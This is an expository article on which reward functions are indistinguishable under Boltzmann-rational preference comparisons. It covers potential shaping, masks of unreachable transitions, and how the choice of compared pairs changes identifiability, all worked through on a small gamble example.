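# Which reward functions give the same Boltzmann-rational preferences over trajectories

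## Rewards, returns and noisy comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number assigned to each step of the agent's behaviour, and the reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. In a video game, the score can often serve as the reward. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write down a suitable rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Reward learning is the attempt to infer the reward function from data about people instead of writing it by hand.

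Reward functions are often learned from comparisons, in which a person sees two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. People make mistakes, especially when the two are close, so researchers combine the reward function with a statistical rule for errors and look for the rewards that best explain the recorded choices. The usual rule makes the log-odds of a choice proportional to the difference in total reward. Choices that follow this rule are called Boltzmann-rational, after a distribution in statistical physics with the same exponential form. Two different reward functions can give the same choice probabilities for every pair that people might be shown, and then no amount of this data can distinguish them. We can determine exactly which reward functions are indistinguishable in this way, but the answer depends on which pairs people compare, the form of their errors and what the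 learner knows beforehand.

### Decision processes and returns

The standard setting is a finite Markov decision process, which has finite sets of states and actions, and transition probabilities τ that give the chance of each successor state s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. The initial state is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. There may also be terminal states, where the agent stays forever and receives no further reward. The learner knows all of this except the reward.

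A reward function R assigns a number R(s,a,s') to each transition from state s by action a to successor state s'. The reward depends on s' because the same action can have different outcomes. A gambler who places the same bet twice may win once and lose once, and a reward that depended only on (s,a) would be the same both times. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) use this form in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and they point out that the choice directly affects which reward functions are indistinguishable. R is defined for every triple (s,a,s'), including transitions that have probability zero and so never occur in any run.

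A trajectory is a whole run from an initial state, an endless sequence of states and actions. Write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards of its successive transitions. Its return is the discounted sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Discounting makes later rewards count for less, and it keeps the endless sum finite. A fragment is a finite stretch of behaviour that may begin in any state. Its return is the same sum cut off at its last transition, with the discounting started afresh at its own first step, so that a transition which comes tenth in a run counts in full when it opens a fragment.

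A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Following a policy from the initial states generates random trajectories, and their expected return measures how good the policy is. The policy order ranks all policies by expected return, and the policies at the top are optimal. A person who compares two trajectories sees two individual outcomes, not the expected return of a policy.

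### A gamble with a safe alternative

One small decision process is enough to illustrate the later results. It comes, with an addition, from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). In state s0 the agent has two actions, "safe" and "risk". The action "safe" leads to a state of the same name, with reward 0. The action "risk" leads with probability 0.5 to the state "win", with reward 11, and with probability 0.5 to the state "lose", with reward −10. All three of these states are terminal. Knox and colleagues let the reward for winning vary, because "risk" is better than "safe" when that reward is above 10 and worse when it is below 10. At 11, "risk" has an expected reward of ½ × 11 − ½ × 10 = 0.5, which is 0.5 more than "safe".

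The added state, t0, is a second initial state. Its only action leads to s0 and gives a reward of 2. Without t0, every trajectory would end after one step and the discount factor γ would have no effect. Here γ = 0.9, and there are six trajectories.

| Start | Outcome | Return |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | safe | 0 |
| s0 | win | 11 |
| s0 | lose | −10 |
| t0 | safe | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 |
| t0 | win | 2 + 0.9 × 11 = 11.9 |
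| t0 | lose | 2 − 0.9 × 10 = −7 |

Starting from t0 is worth 2 points more than starting from s0 if the agent then plays safe, 0.9 more if it wins and 3 more if it loses. The difference varies because the extra step delays later gains and losses, which shrinks both. The learner has to recover four numbers, 2, 0, 11 and −10, from people's choices between these runs.

### The Boltzmann comparison

Suppose a person compares two trajectories with returns G1 and G2. In a Boltzmann comparison the probability of choosing the first is

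P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G1 − G2))).

Equivalently, the log-odds of the choice, log(P/(1 − P)), equal β(G1 − G2). The constant β, called the inverse temperature, sets how strongly a difference in return affects the choice. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the choice is completely random when β is zero, and the person always picks the better option as β goes to infinity.

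Suppose β = 0.1 in the example and both runs start in s0. The return from a win is 11 points higher than from the safe outcome, so the log-odds are 1.1 and the person picks the win about 75% of the time. The safe outcome beats a loss by 10 points, so the person picks it 73% of the time, and they pick a win over a loss 89% of the time. A win that started from t0 beats a win that started from s0 by only 0.9 points, and the person prefers it 52% of the time. With β = 1, the person would choose the win over the safe outcome in all but about 17 cases in a million. Since β multiplies the return, doubling β changes the person's choices in the same way as doubling the rewards, so the scale of the reward needs a separate argument.

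*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to work on chess that Ernst Zermelo published in the late 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model. In its original form, each item i has a positive strength πᵢ, and i beats j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). Setting the strength of a trajectory to exp(βG) gives the Boltzmann comparison.

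Several arguments support a formula of this shape. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed, as an axiom, that the relative odds of choosing one item over another should stay the same whatever other items are available. If p(i) is the probability of choosing i from the full set, the axiom implies that the probability of choosing i from a smaller set is p(i) divided by the sum of p over that smaller set. For a set of two, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with strengths that are unique up to a common factor. I. J. Good had derived the same formula in 1955 from the condition that the odds of i against k should equal the odds of i against j times the odds of j against k. In the gamble, the odds of win against safe are about 3.00 and those of safe against lose are about 2.72. Their product, about 8.17, equals the odds of win against lose. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums,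 so the log-odds must be a difference between two scores, one for each item.

Neither argument establishes what the score measures. Equating a person's score for a trajectory with β times its discounted return is a further, substantial assumption about people. Even without it, the formula cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because each item has a single score. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe this limitation in terms of free parameters: n items have n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but the model has only n − 1 numbers to fit them. The six trajectories of the gamble have fifteen probabilities, which the model must fit with five numbers. Their returns are constrained further, because only four rewards generate all six.

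### From chess to reward models

Christiano and colleagues applied the rule to deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent both the policy and the reward. Their agents learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. One network predicted a reward for each step, and training adjusted it so that the summed rewards for each clip made the recorded choices likely under the Boltzmann rule. Meanwhile, the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward. Each experiment with human judges took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

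Their version differs from the formula above in three ways. The clips were fragments of trajectories, generally starting in different states partway through a run. They summed the rewards in each clip without discounting, which treats the judge as indifferent to when things happen within it. They also assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is far better than the other.

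Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that nearly all recent research on learning rewards from such preferences still assumed that people's choices depend only on each segment's summed reward. The best-known application is training language models, where a person compares two responses to the same prompt and the reward model gives each response one score. In the terms used here, each response is a fragment with a single transition. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry formulation as the default objective for such reward models.

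### When two reward functions are equivalent

The rule's choice probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change them. Statisticians usually fix the constant by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about reward models, where pairwise data identify only differences in reward. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to have an average of zero, partly because the comparisons do not determine where zero lies.

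When each chess player has a separate score, game results determine the scores up to an additive constant, provided the games link all the players. Recovering a reward function from comparisons of trajectories is harder, because each trajectory's score is a sum of rewards and many trajectories share the same transitions. It requires working out which changes to the rewards leave every difference in return the same. Theorists already knew of changes that preserve the optimal policies, such as potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state, or moving reward between the possible successors of an action while keeping its expected value. But preserving the optimal policies does not guarantee that a change also preserves a person's preferences between trajectories.

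Skalse and colleagues were the first to formally characterise this ambiguity for trajectory comparisons. They treat any source of data as a map f from a reward function R to the data that R would produce. Two reward functions R1 and R2 are equivalent for that source when f(R1) = f(R2). A learner who fits the data perfectly can therefore end up with any reward function equivalent to the true one.

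The classes depend heavily on f. If the data consist of the best action in s0, rewards of 11 and 12 for winning fall in the same class, because risk is the best action under both, while a reward of 9 falls in another. If the data are the numerical returns of all six trajectories, 11 and 12 fall in different classes. A second map, g, shows whether an ambiguity does any harm. It takes a reward function to whatever the learner wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The data suffice for this computation if any two reward functions with the same value of f also have the same value of g.

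For Boltzmann comparisons, f(R) is the full list of choice probabilities. The analysis makes its largest idealisation by assuming infinitely many comparisons of every pair, so that the learner knows each probability exactly. Real data sets fall well short of this. If the reward for winning were 9 instead of 11, the probability of choosing win over safe would drop from 75% to 71%, and the best action would switch from risk to safe. After a hundred comparisons of win and safe, the standard error would still be about four percentage points, as large as that drop. Skalse and colleagues list finite data among the limitations of their analysis, along with the assumption that people choose according to the model. Although more answers would eventually distinguish 9 from 11, the infinite-data assumption is still useful because it isolates the ambiguity that no number of answers can resolve, which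 is between reward functions with the same f.

In the gamble, f(R) consists of fifteen probabilities, one for each pair of the six trajectories. If we ignore rewards on impossible transitions, a reward function is a choice of four numbers, and the equivalence class of the true reward function contains every choice that gives the same fifteen probabilities.

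## From choice probabilities back to rewards

To find this equivalence class, Skalse and colleagues work backwards from the choice probabilities to the returns, and then to the rewards. Here, people compare whole trajectories, the two trajectories in a pair may begin in different initial states, and the learner knows β.

### From log-odds to returns

Dividing the log-odds of choosing one trajectory over another by β gives the difference in their returns. In the gamble, the win and the safe outcome both start from s0. If β = 0.1 and the log-odds of choosing the win over the safe outcome are 1.1, the win's return is 11 higher.

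A learner can recover all the returns by comparing every other trajectory with a single reference trajectory, such as the run that starts in s0 and loses.

| Trajectory | Log-odds against the reference | Return above the reference |
|---|---|---|
| s0, safe | 1.0 | 10 |
| s0, win | 2.1 | 21 |
| t0, safe | 1.2 | 12 |
| t0, win | 2.19 | 21.9 |
| t0, lose | 0.3 | 3 |

The true returns are 10 lower than the numbers in the last column, because the reference has a return of −10. The learner cannot infer this −10 from comparisons, so it can recover G only up to one additive constant.

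The reference need not appear in every pair. If people compare A with B and B with C, the learner can add the two differences to get the difference between A and C, so five well-chosen pairs are enough for the six trajectories of the gamble. A chain of comparisons must connect each trajectory to every other. Otherwise, the trajectories fall into separate groups, each with its own unknown constant, and the learner can raise all the returns in one group by any amount without changing the predicted choice in any compared pair. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar chain argument for a harder problem, in which several people judge trajectories and some may systematically prefer the worse one. The learner there must also work out whom to trust, and it could reverse every return and every judgement of trust together without changing its predictions.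 A known, positive β rules out that reversal.

When no chain of comparisons links two groups of trajectories, the rewards they share can sometimes determine how their returns compare. Suppose people compare the two losing runs with each other, and the other four runs among themselves, but never a losing run with any of the four. If the six returns were unrelated numbers, adding 100 to the returns of both losing runs would change none of these comparisons. The shared rewards rule this out. If the learner sets the reward for playing safe to 0, comparisons among the four runs put the reward for leaving t0 at 2. With L for the reward for losing, the losing run from t0 is then worth 2 + 0.9L and the one from s0 is worth L. The observed difference of 3 gives 2 − 0.1L = 3, so L = −10. Whether this method works depends on the process, whereas a chain of comparisons through all the trajectories always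 works. *ResponseRank* (2025), which introduces a method for learning reward models from the strength of preferences, makes the related point that a language model's reward model scores responses by their features, so similar comparisons can connect features as well as individual responses.

With a finite data set, the recorded choices linking two groups of trajectories have to go both ways. If they all favour the same group, the fit keeps improving as the estimated reward gap between the groups grows, so no finite estimate is best. This could easily happen in the gamble with β = 1, where people almost never choose the safe outcome over the win. The problem does not arise when the learner knows the exact probabilities, because the Boltzmann rule never gives a probability of 0 or 1.

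### Log-odds that fit no return function

Chains of comparisons can also test the model. By Good's condition on the odds, the log-odds of A against B and of B against C must add up to the log-odds of A against C. The log-odds therefore sum to zero around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A. If the sum around any cycle is not zero, no return function fits the log-odds.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that the condition is also sufficient for a score to exist. If the comparisons connect all the items and every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, some set of scores reproduces the log-odds if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. To construct the scores, Xing gives one reference item the score zero and every other item the sum of the log-odds along some path from that item to the reference. Any two paths from the same item give the same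 score, because following one out and the other back forms a cycle, around which the log-odds sum to zero.

The model has only five numbers to fit the fifteen log-odds of the gamble, so the log-odds must pass ten independent cycle tests. The shared rewards add two further conditions: the gap between winning and playing safe, and the gap between playing safe and losing, must each be 0.9 times as large from t0 as from s0. With β = 0.1, for example, the log-odds for the win are 0.99 from t0 and 1.1 from s0. People who discounted at a different rate than the learner assumed would pass every cycle test but fail these two conditions. Together, the tests and conditions leave only three of the fifteen log-odds free to vary.

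Data can fail the cycle test even when the majorities are consistent. Xing gives an example with three items, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. At one setting, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, so the majority prefers the better item in every pair. But the log-odds of A over B (0.4) and B over C (2.0) add up to 2.4, while the log-odds of A over C are only 0.4. In Xing's model, this happens because people pay more attention to some pairs than to others, which gives each pair its own β. If all three pairs are equally common, a learner that fits one score per item will rank B above A, because B's large margin over C raises B's score.

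Real votes contain sampling error, so their cycle sums are never exactly zero and have to be compared with what chance would produce. Xing examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs among 32 models. About 4.2% of the squared variation in the log-odds was cyclic, which means no set of scores could reproduce it. In data simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, the average was 2.5%, and fewer than one simulation in a hundred reached 4.2%. The departure is probably real but small, since the best set of scores loses about 0.003 bits of information per comparison. It doesn't show that any single voter is inconsistent, because pooling votes from different people and prompts can itself create cycles.

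Passing the cycle test shows that some score fits the choice probabilities, but we still have to assume that this score is β times the return. Suppose people prefer concise answers, and this preference adds the same bonus to a given answer's score in every comparison. The bonuses cancel around each cycle, just as rewards do, so the data still pass the test and the learner recovers a score that mixes the two.

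### Masks and potential shaping

Once the learner knows G up to a constant, the remaining step is to find which changes to R shift every return by the same amount.

The simplest changes to the reward function leave every return the same. A transition is reachable if it occurs in some possible trajectory from an initial state. Transitions with probability zero are unreachable, and so are transitions out of states that no such trajectory visits. The learner can set the rewards for unreachable transitions to anything, because they are not part of any return. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change a mask. A mask of a set of transitions changes the rewards inside the set freely and leaves all the others as they are. In the gamble, the action "safe" never leads to the state "win", so the reward R(s0, safe, win) could be a million. If the process also had a state u0 with an action leading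 to s0, but no trajectory from an initial state visited u0, the reward for that action could also be anything, even though the transition has positive probability.

The other change comes from work on training agents. An agent that rarely receives reward learns slowly, so designers add extra rewards to guide it, a practice called reward shaping. This can go badly wrong, as in a 1998 experiment quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not punishing it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

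*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the paper presented in Klassen's slides, proved that potential shaping avoids such mistakes because it never changes which policies are optimal. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s', where Φ(s) is called the potential of s. A rider gains potential by approaching the goal and loses it by turning away, so circling brings no overall gain.

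Its effect on a single trajectory follows from a short calculation. Over the first three steps, the added rewards come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Here s₀ is the first state of the run, s₁ the second, and so on. Each potential in between appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. After n steps, the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The potential has only finitely many values, so the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as the run goes on, and for the whole trajectory

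G' = G − Φ(s₀).

Shaping moves reward to earlier or later points in a run and changes the return only by the potential of the state where the run began. This is part of Lemma B.1 in the paper by Skalse and colleagues.

The cancellation requires a potential of zero in every terminal state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which nonzero potentials change the agent's choice. From a state with potential zero, the agent chooses between two terminal states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent chooses the first state even though its original reward is lower. Shaping has added 900 to one reward and 9 to the other, and these amounts remain because a terminal state gives no further reward. If the agent kept collecting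 shaping rewards while it stayed there, they would gradually cancel the added amounts.

Potential shaping leaves comparisons between trajectories unchanged exactly when it lowers all returns by the same amount k. Since G' = G − Φ(s₀), this happens if and only if Φ equals k in every initial state. Skalse and colleagues call this k-initial potential shaping. States that are neither initial nor terminal may have any potential.

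### Why no other change works

There might have been further ways to shift all returns equally. Lemma B.3 of Skalse and colleagues excludes them. Suppose that R and R' are two reward functions and that

G'(ξ) = G(ξ) − k

for every possible trajectory ξ from an initial state. The proof recovers a potential from the returns themselves.

Take any state s that a run can reach, and cut a run through s into two parts. The first part, ζ, takes n steps from an initial state to s. The second part, η, continues from s forever. Its return, with the discounting started afresh at s, is the return-to-go. The whole run has the return G(ζ) + γⁿG(η) under R, and G'(ζ) + γⁿG'(η) under R'. By assumption the first exceeds the second by k, and solving for the difference in return-to-go gives

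G(η) − G'(η) = (k − G(ζ) + G'(ζ)) / γⁿ.

The right side does not depend on η, so the difference in return-to-go is the same however the run continues after s. The difference is also the same however the run reached s, because the left side does not depend on ζ. It therefore depends only on s, and we write it as Φ(s).

This Φ has the properties of a k-initial potential. If s is an initial state, the first part of the run can be empty, so we can set n = 0, and the formula gives Φ(s) = k. The return-to-go from a terminal state is zero under both reward functions, so Φ is zero there.

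Now take a reachable transition (s,a,s') and let the run continue from s' in any possible way. The return-to-go from s is the reward for this transition plus γ times the return-to-go from s'. Writing this down for R and for R' and subtracting gives

Φ(s) = R(s,a,s') − R'(s,a,s') + γΦ(s'),

which rearranges to R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s). On every reachable transition, then, R' is a k-initial potential shaping of R. On unreachable transitions the two may differ in any way, and a mask accounts for that.

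*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves a similar converse by analogy with physics, where the energy needed to move an object through a conservative force field depends only on where the object starts and ends. The paper calls a reward function conservative if all infinite trajectories from the same state have the same return, and proves that every conservative reward function is the shaping term of some bounded potential. Applied to the difference R' − R, this is nearly Lemma B.3. The paper needs no mask because its trajectories may start in any state and its reward functions cover only the allowed transitions.

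Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, but about policies. They showed that any other kind of added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the process. Their proof relies on processes in which any state can lead to any other. Jenner and colleagues showed that a much smaller range of processes is enough, for example when the designer knows that an agent moves on a grid but not where the walls are. In a single process with known transition probabilities, the claim about policies is generally false, because many other changes to the reward keep the same policies optimal. Lemma B.3 does hold in a single known process, because it has a stronger premise, about the return of every individual trajectory.

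### The equivalence class

The log-odds determine G up to a constant, and Lemma B.3 describes every reward function that shifts G by a constant. Boltzmann comparisons between all possible trajectories from initial states therefore determine the reward function exactly up to k-initial potential shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions (Theorem 3.9 of Skalse and colleagues).

In the gamble, any permitted potential therefore has the same value k in the two initial states, s0 and t0, and is zero in the three terminal states. The table compares a permitted potential with k = 5 to one that isn't permitted because it is 5 in t0 and 0 in s0.

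| | True reward function | Φ(t0) = 5, Φ(s0) = 5 | Φ(t0) = 5, Φ(s0) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, t0 to s0 | 2 | 1.5 | −3 |
| Reward, safe | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Reward, win | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Reward, lose | −10 | −15 | −10 |
| Return, s0 then safe | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Return, s0 then win | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Return, s0 then lose | −10 | −15 | −10 |
| Return, t0 then safe | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Return, t0 then win | 11.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
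| Return, t0 then lose | −7 | −12 | −12 |

With k = 5, the reward for leaving t0 becomes 2 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 1.5, and the other three rewards fall by 5. Every return falls by 5, so all fifteen choice probabilities stay the same.

When only t0 has a potential of 5, the runs from t0 lose 5 points and those from s0 lose none. The probability that people prefer the safe run from t0 to the safe run from s0 drops from about 0.55 to 0.43, and for the two winning runs it drops from 0.52 to 0.40. Only pairs with the same start are unaffected. This change is still potential shaping and preserves the optimal policies, but it would show in people's choices.

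For any k, the four rewards are 2 − 0.1k, −k, 11 − k and −10 − k. At k = 20 they are 0, −20, −9 and −30, and at k = −10 they are 3, 10, 21 and 0. The comparisons therefore don't determine the sign of any single reward, but they do determine that winning is worth 11 more than playing safe, that losing is worth 10 less than playing safe, and that the reward for leaving t0 is 2 more than a tenth of the safe reward. These three correspond to the three log-odds that can vary freely.

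The choice probabilities determine the returns up to an additive constant, but adding a constant to every reward can change those probabilities. For example, adding 1 to each of the four rewards raises the returns of runs from s0 by 1 and those of runs from t0 by 1.9, because a run from t0 collects the extra reward twice. The probability of preferring the safe run from t0 would then rise from 0.55 to 0.57. In a process without terminal states, adding a constant c to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every run collects it forever and every return rises by c/(1 − γ). This is equivalent to potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

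The equation for Φ in the proof can also be used to check whether two reward functions are equivalent. The check starts from the terminal states, where Φ is zero, and works backwards. For the rewards 1.5, −5, 6 and −15, each of the three transitions out of s0 gives Φ(s0) = 5, and the transition out of t0 then gives 2 − 1.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 as well. All the values agree, so these rewards are equivalent to the true ones. If instead the reward for winning were 9 and the rest were correct, the transition to "win" would require Φ(s0) = 2 and the transition to "safe" would require Φ(s0) = 0, so no potential would satisfy both.

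Most processes leave more freedom in the choice of reward function than the gamble does, because they have states between the start and the end. In a maze of 100 reachable squares, where every run begins at the one entrance and ends at the one exit, the potential is zero at the exit, an arbitrary constant k at the entrance, and any value on each of the other 98 squares. Since γ is below 1, different potentials produce different rewards, so the equivalence class has 99 free numbers in addition to whatever the mask allows. Two equivalent reward functions might therefore show no resemblance when compared square by square.

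Researchers who want to measure how far apart two reward functions are sometimes remove the effects of potential shaping first. Jenner and colleagues, for instance, give a rule that picks one representative from each set of reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. Such a rule suits a study of optimal policies, but it removes differences that matter for comparisons across initial states. It would assign the same representative to the true rewards of the gamble and to the rewards with Φ(t0) = 5 and Φ(s0) = 0, although people would choose differently under the two.

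Potentials that help an agent learn are also likely to fall outside the class. Klassen points out that learning would be easy if Φ(s) equalled the expected return of the best policy from s, since the best achievable return under the shaped rewards would then be zero from every state. In the gamble, this potential is 0.5 in s0 and 0.5 × 0.9 + 2 = 2.45 in t0. The values differ because t0 is the better place to start, and people's choices between the two starts depend on that advantage.

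If people could report the return of each trajectory as a number, the learner would find out little more about the reward function than it does from comparisons. By Theorem 3.7 of Skalse and colleagues, exact returns determine the reward function up to zero-initial potential shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions. The potential must be 0 in every initial state, whereas comparisons allow it to be any constant k there. In the gamble, exact returns settle all four rewards. In the maze, they reduce the 99 free numbers only to 98, because the learner still can't tell when, within a run, the reward arrives. A learner with comparisons could work out every exact return if it found out the return of a single trajectory. In some processes, one return is already known. If a run can begin in a terminal state, its return is zero under every reward function, and comparing the other trajectories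 with it gives their exact returns.

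## How the pairs compared change the answer

The equivalence class derived above applies when people compare whole trajectories and the two trajectories in a pair can start from any two initial states. Few data sets meet both conditions, since people often judge short clips or two answers to the same prompt. The equivalence class depends on which pairs people compare, and it can be as small as a single reward function (ignoring rewards on impossible transitions) or much larger than the one derived above.

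### Reading the class off a matrix

The same calculation works for any set of pairs. Every return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weight of each transition is its discounted visit count. A transition taken on the first step has weight 1, one taken on the second has weight γ, and so on. If a transition occurs more than once, its weights add up, so with γ = 0.9, one taken on the first and third steps has weight 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, collect these weights in a matrix Γ, which turns a list of rewards into a list of returns. They attach rewards to states, but the construction is the same for transitions. For the gamble, the matrix has six rows and four columns.

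| Run | t0 to s0 | safe | win | lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, safe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s0, win | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| s0, lose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| t0, safe | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| t0, win | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| t0, lose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

For each pair that people compare, subtracting one trajectory's row from the other's gives a difference row. For win against safe from s0, this is (0, −1, 1, 0). Multiplying the difference row by the rewards gives the difference in return, which can be computed from the log-odds because β is known. A change to the rewards therefore leaves the preferences the same exactly when every difference row multiplied by that change gives zero. These changes form the null space of the matrix of difference rows, so the number of free parameters is the number of rewards minus the number of independent difference rows.

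When people compare all six runs, three difference rows are independent:

- win against safe, both from s0: (0, −1, 1, 0)
- lose against safe, both from s0: (0, −1, 0, 1)
- safe from t0 against safe from s0: (1, −0.1, 0, 0)

The other twelve pairs add no constraints, because their rows are combinations of these three. The first two rows force the rewards for safe, win and lose to change by the same amount, x, and the third forces the reward for leaving t0 to change by 0.1x. This leaves one free parameter out of four, and setting x = −k gives the k-initial potential shaping of the previous section.

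Even a process with infinitely many trajectories has only finitely many rewards, and the number of independent difference rows can't exceed the number of rewards. A finite set of well-chosen pairs therefore contains all the information, provided that the learner knows the exact choice probability for each. The method also works for restrictions that no general theorem covers. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when fragments must have a minimum or maximum length, but computing the null space answers the question for any particular process.

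### Fragments of any length

Comparisons of fragments can give far more information about the reward than comparisons of whole runs. If people compare all possible fragments, these include the empty fragment, which has one state, no transitions and a return of 0. A fragment with a single transition has the return R(s,a,s'), so the log-odds of choosing it over the empty fragment are βR(s,a,s'), and dividing by β gives the reward. This proves Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues, which states that such comparisons determine the reward function except on impossible transitions.

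In matrix terms, each of these pairs has a difference row with a single 1 in it, so the null space contains only zero and the gamble has no free parameters. The mask is also smaller than before, because fragments may begin anywhere and people can therefore judge a possible transition even if no run from an initial state reaches it. Their judgments would determine even the reward for leaving u0, the state from the earlier example that no run visits.

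Comparisons of fragments reveal potential shaping because the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which vanishes in an endless run, remains in a fragment. The change in a fragment's return therefore depends on where it ends as well as where it begins. The empty fragment's return doesn't change. Comparisons of whole runs can't detect the potential of 5 in both s0 and t0, but it lowers the reward for winning from 11 to 6. With β = 0.1, the probability of choosing the win over the empty fragment falls from about 0.75 to 0.65, and the probability of choosing the safe outcome over the empty fragment falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

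Comparisons between fragments of one and two transitions are enough to find the reward for every transition. This avoids asking people to judge an empty fragment, which is an odd question because it amounts to whether a transition is better than nothing happening. When a person compares a fragment of two transitions with its own first transition, the shared transition cancels, leaving γ times the reward for the second. In the gamble, leaving t0 and then winning beats only leaving t0 by 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. This gives the learner the reward for every transition that can follow another, and the learner can find the reward for any other transition from a comparison with one of these. The method assumes that people judge a fragment that stops mid-run only by the rewards it contains, not by what they expect to happen next.

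The variation in length is essential. If both fragments in each pair have n transitions and neither continues past the end of a run, adding a constant c to every reward raises both returns by c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹), so the preferences don't change. Knox and colleagues assume equal lengths within each pair. They prove that preferences based on summed reward may then fail to identify the optimal policies when runs from the same state can differ in length.

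### Runs that share a start

Now suppose that people compare whole runs, but only runs that begin in the same state. Nothing in the data links one initial state to another. Two reward functions R and R' are equivalent if, for each initial state i, there is some constant kᵢ such that

G'(ξ) = G(ξ) − kᵢ

for every possible trajectory ξ from i. Lemma B.3 assumed a single constant k for all initial states, but its proof also works with this weaker premise.

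The formula in that proof for the difference in return-to-go from a state s now contains kᵢ instead of k. The difference still does not depend on how the run reached s, including which initial state it started from. Φ(s) therefore has a single value even if runs from several initial states pass through s, and Φ(i) = kᵢ for each initial state i. The rest of the proof is unchanged and shows that R' is a potential shaping of R on every reachable transition.

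Conversely, every potential shaping is undetectable in this design because it subtracts the same Φ(i) from both returns in a pair. Comparisons of runs that share a start therefore determine the reward function up to any potential shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions.

In the gamble, the two runs start in the same state in six of the fifteen pairs. The three difference rows from t0 are 0.9 times those from s0, so only two of the six rows are independent and two of the four parameters are free. The rewards for safe, win and lose can still change only together, but the reward for leaving t0 can now be anything, because both runs in any pair from t0 include it.

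The table shows which questions would detect two of these changes. Each entry is the probability of choosing the first option when β = 0.1.

| Pair | True rewards | Φ = 5 in s0 and t0 | Φ = 5 in t0 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 win, or s0 safe | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| t0 safe, or s0 safe | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| s0 win, or the empty fragment | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| t0 to s0, or the empty fragment | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

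Shared rewards cannot link the different starts here, although in the previous section they sometimes linked groups of runs that people had never compared with each other. For any choice of constants in the non-terminal initial states, some potential takes those values, and shaping with it produces a reward function that fits the data. Only a comparison between runs from different starts can link them, and in the gamble one such pair reduces the free parameters from two to one. A process with m initial states needs at most m − 1 such pairs, as long as they connect all the starts.

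If a process has a single initial state, every Φ meets the requirement of taking the same value k in all initial states, so potential shaping never changes preferences between whole trajectories.

### When start states should match

It is sometimes useful not to detect shaping. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a proposed reward function agrees with a person's ranking of behaviours. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

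In the driving example, a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. The fourth option is a risky trip that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, for an expected return of 4. The reward function ranks the risky trip above staying parked, while a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

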